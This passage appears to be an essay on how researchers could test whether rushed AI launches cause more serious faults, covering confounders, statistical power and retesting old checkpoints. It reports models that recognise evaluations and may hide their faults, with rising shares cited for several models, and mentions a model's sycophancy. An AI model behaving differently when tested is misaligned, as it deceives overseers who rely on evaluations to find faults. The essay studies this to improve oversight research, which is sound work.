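For each release, researchers would want to know when testers got access and reported results, which versions they tested, how many hours they worked, and what launch date managers had in mind before testing began. They would also need a list of serious faults found before launch and in, say, the first 90 days afterwards. People who don't know how long the testing took should grade those faults, since knowing that a launch was rushed may make graders harsher.

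Outsiders could compare a company's launches close to a rival's with its other launches. If better tools fully explain short testing, a rival's plans shouldn't affect testing time. If testing time regularly shrinks when a rival is about to launch, schedule pressure is the more likely cause. Cohen, Gurun and Li used holidays in a similar way to study drug approvals. The comparison is less clean for AI, since a company may launch early because its model tested well.

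Researchers could also measure the improvement in tools directly. Developers could supply old checkpoints with faults that were discovered only after release. Two teams of testers who didn't know about those faults could then examine the checkpoints for a week, one using the tools available when the models came out and the other using current ones. The difference in how quickly the teams found the faults would show how large a cut in testing time the better tools could justify. Famous faults, such as GPT-4o's sycophancy, would be useless because every tester would look for them.

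The comparison between testing time and later faults has more confounders, meaning other factors that could produce or hide a link:

- **The size of the advance.** Developers may test a large advance for longer, and it may also have more faults. Longer testing would then appear to cause faults, much as a difficult drug application can make a deadline look dangerous.
- **The number of users.** A popular model reveals more of its faults because more people use it. Limited releases such as Mythos 5.1 would look safer than they are.
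- **Better detection after release.** If outsiders also have better tools, they will find more faults in recent models, even if developers miss no more than they used to.
- **Test awareness.** Models that recognise tests may hide their faults.

Test awareness makes the question especially hard to answer because it has risen over the same period. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) compiles Anthropic's figures for the share of audit transcripts in which a model's internal activity suggested that it recognised a test and let this influence a choice. In order of release, the share was 32% for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. If later models turned out to have more undetected faults, researchers studying these four couldn't easily tell whether shorter testing or greater awareness was the cause. They couldn't correct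 for awareness either, because, according to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how it changes a model's behaviour.

Even with perfect data, there are too few releases to show whether rushed models have more serious faults. The public record contains about twenty since March 2023, most of them from OpenAI and Anthropic. Suppose ten were rushed and ten were not, and the true chance of a serious fault was 50% for each rushed model and 20% for each of the others. Fisher's exact test, a standard test for small samples, would detect even a difference this large only about 13% of the time. Detecting it 80% of the time would take about 45 releases in each group. At the rate of the past three and a half years, that would take more than another decade.

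The real position is worse, because releases from the same company aren't independent. They share managers, tools and habits, so a fifth release from one company adds less information than a first release from another. Statisticians can estimate the loss. If *n* releases come in equal groups of *m* from each company, and *ρ* is the correlation between releases from the same company, then:

effective number of releases = n ÷ (1 + (m − 1) × ρ)

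If releases from the same company have a correlation of 0.3, 20 releases, five from each of four companies, provide about as much information as nine independent releases. Comparing each company only with itself avoids part of this problem but leaves only five releases per comparison.

Retesting old checkpoints with current tools would provide more data, because each fault counts as an observation and one model may have dozens. It would also take weeks instead of years. But it would show only how much faster the tools have become. Researchers would still need companies' internal schedules to learn whether managers had cut testing time by more than the tools allowed.
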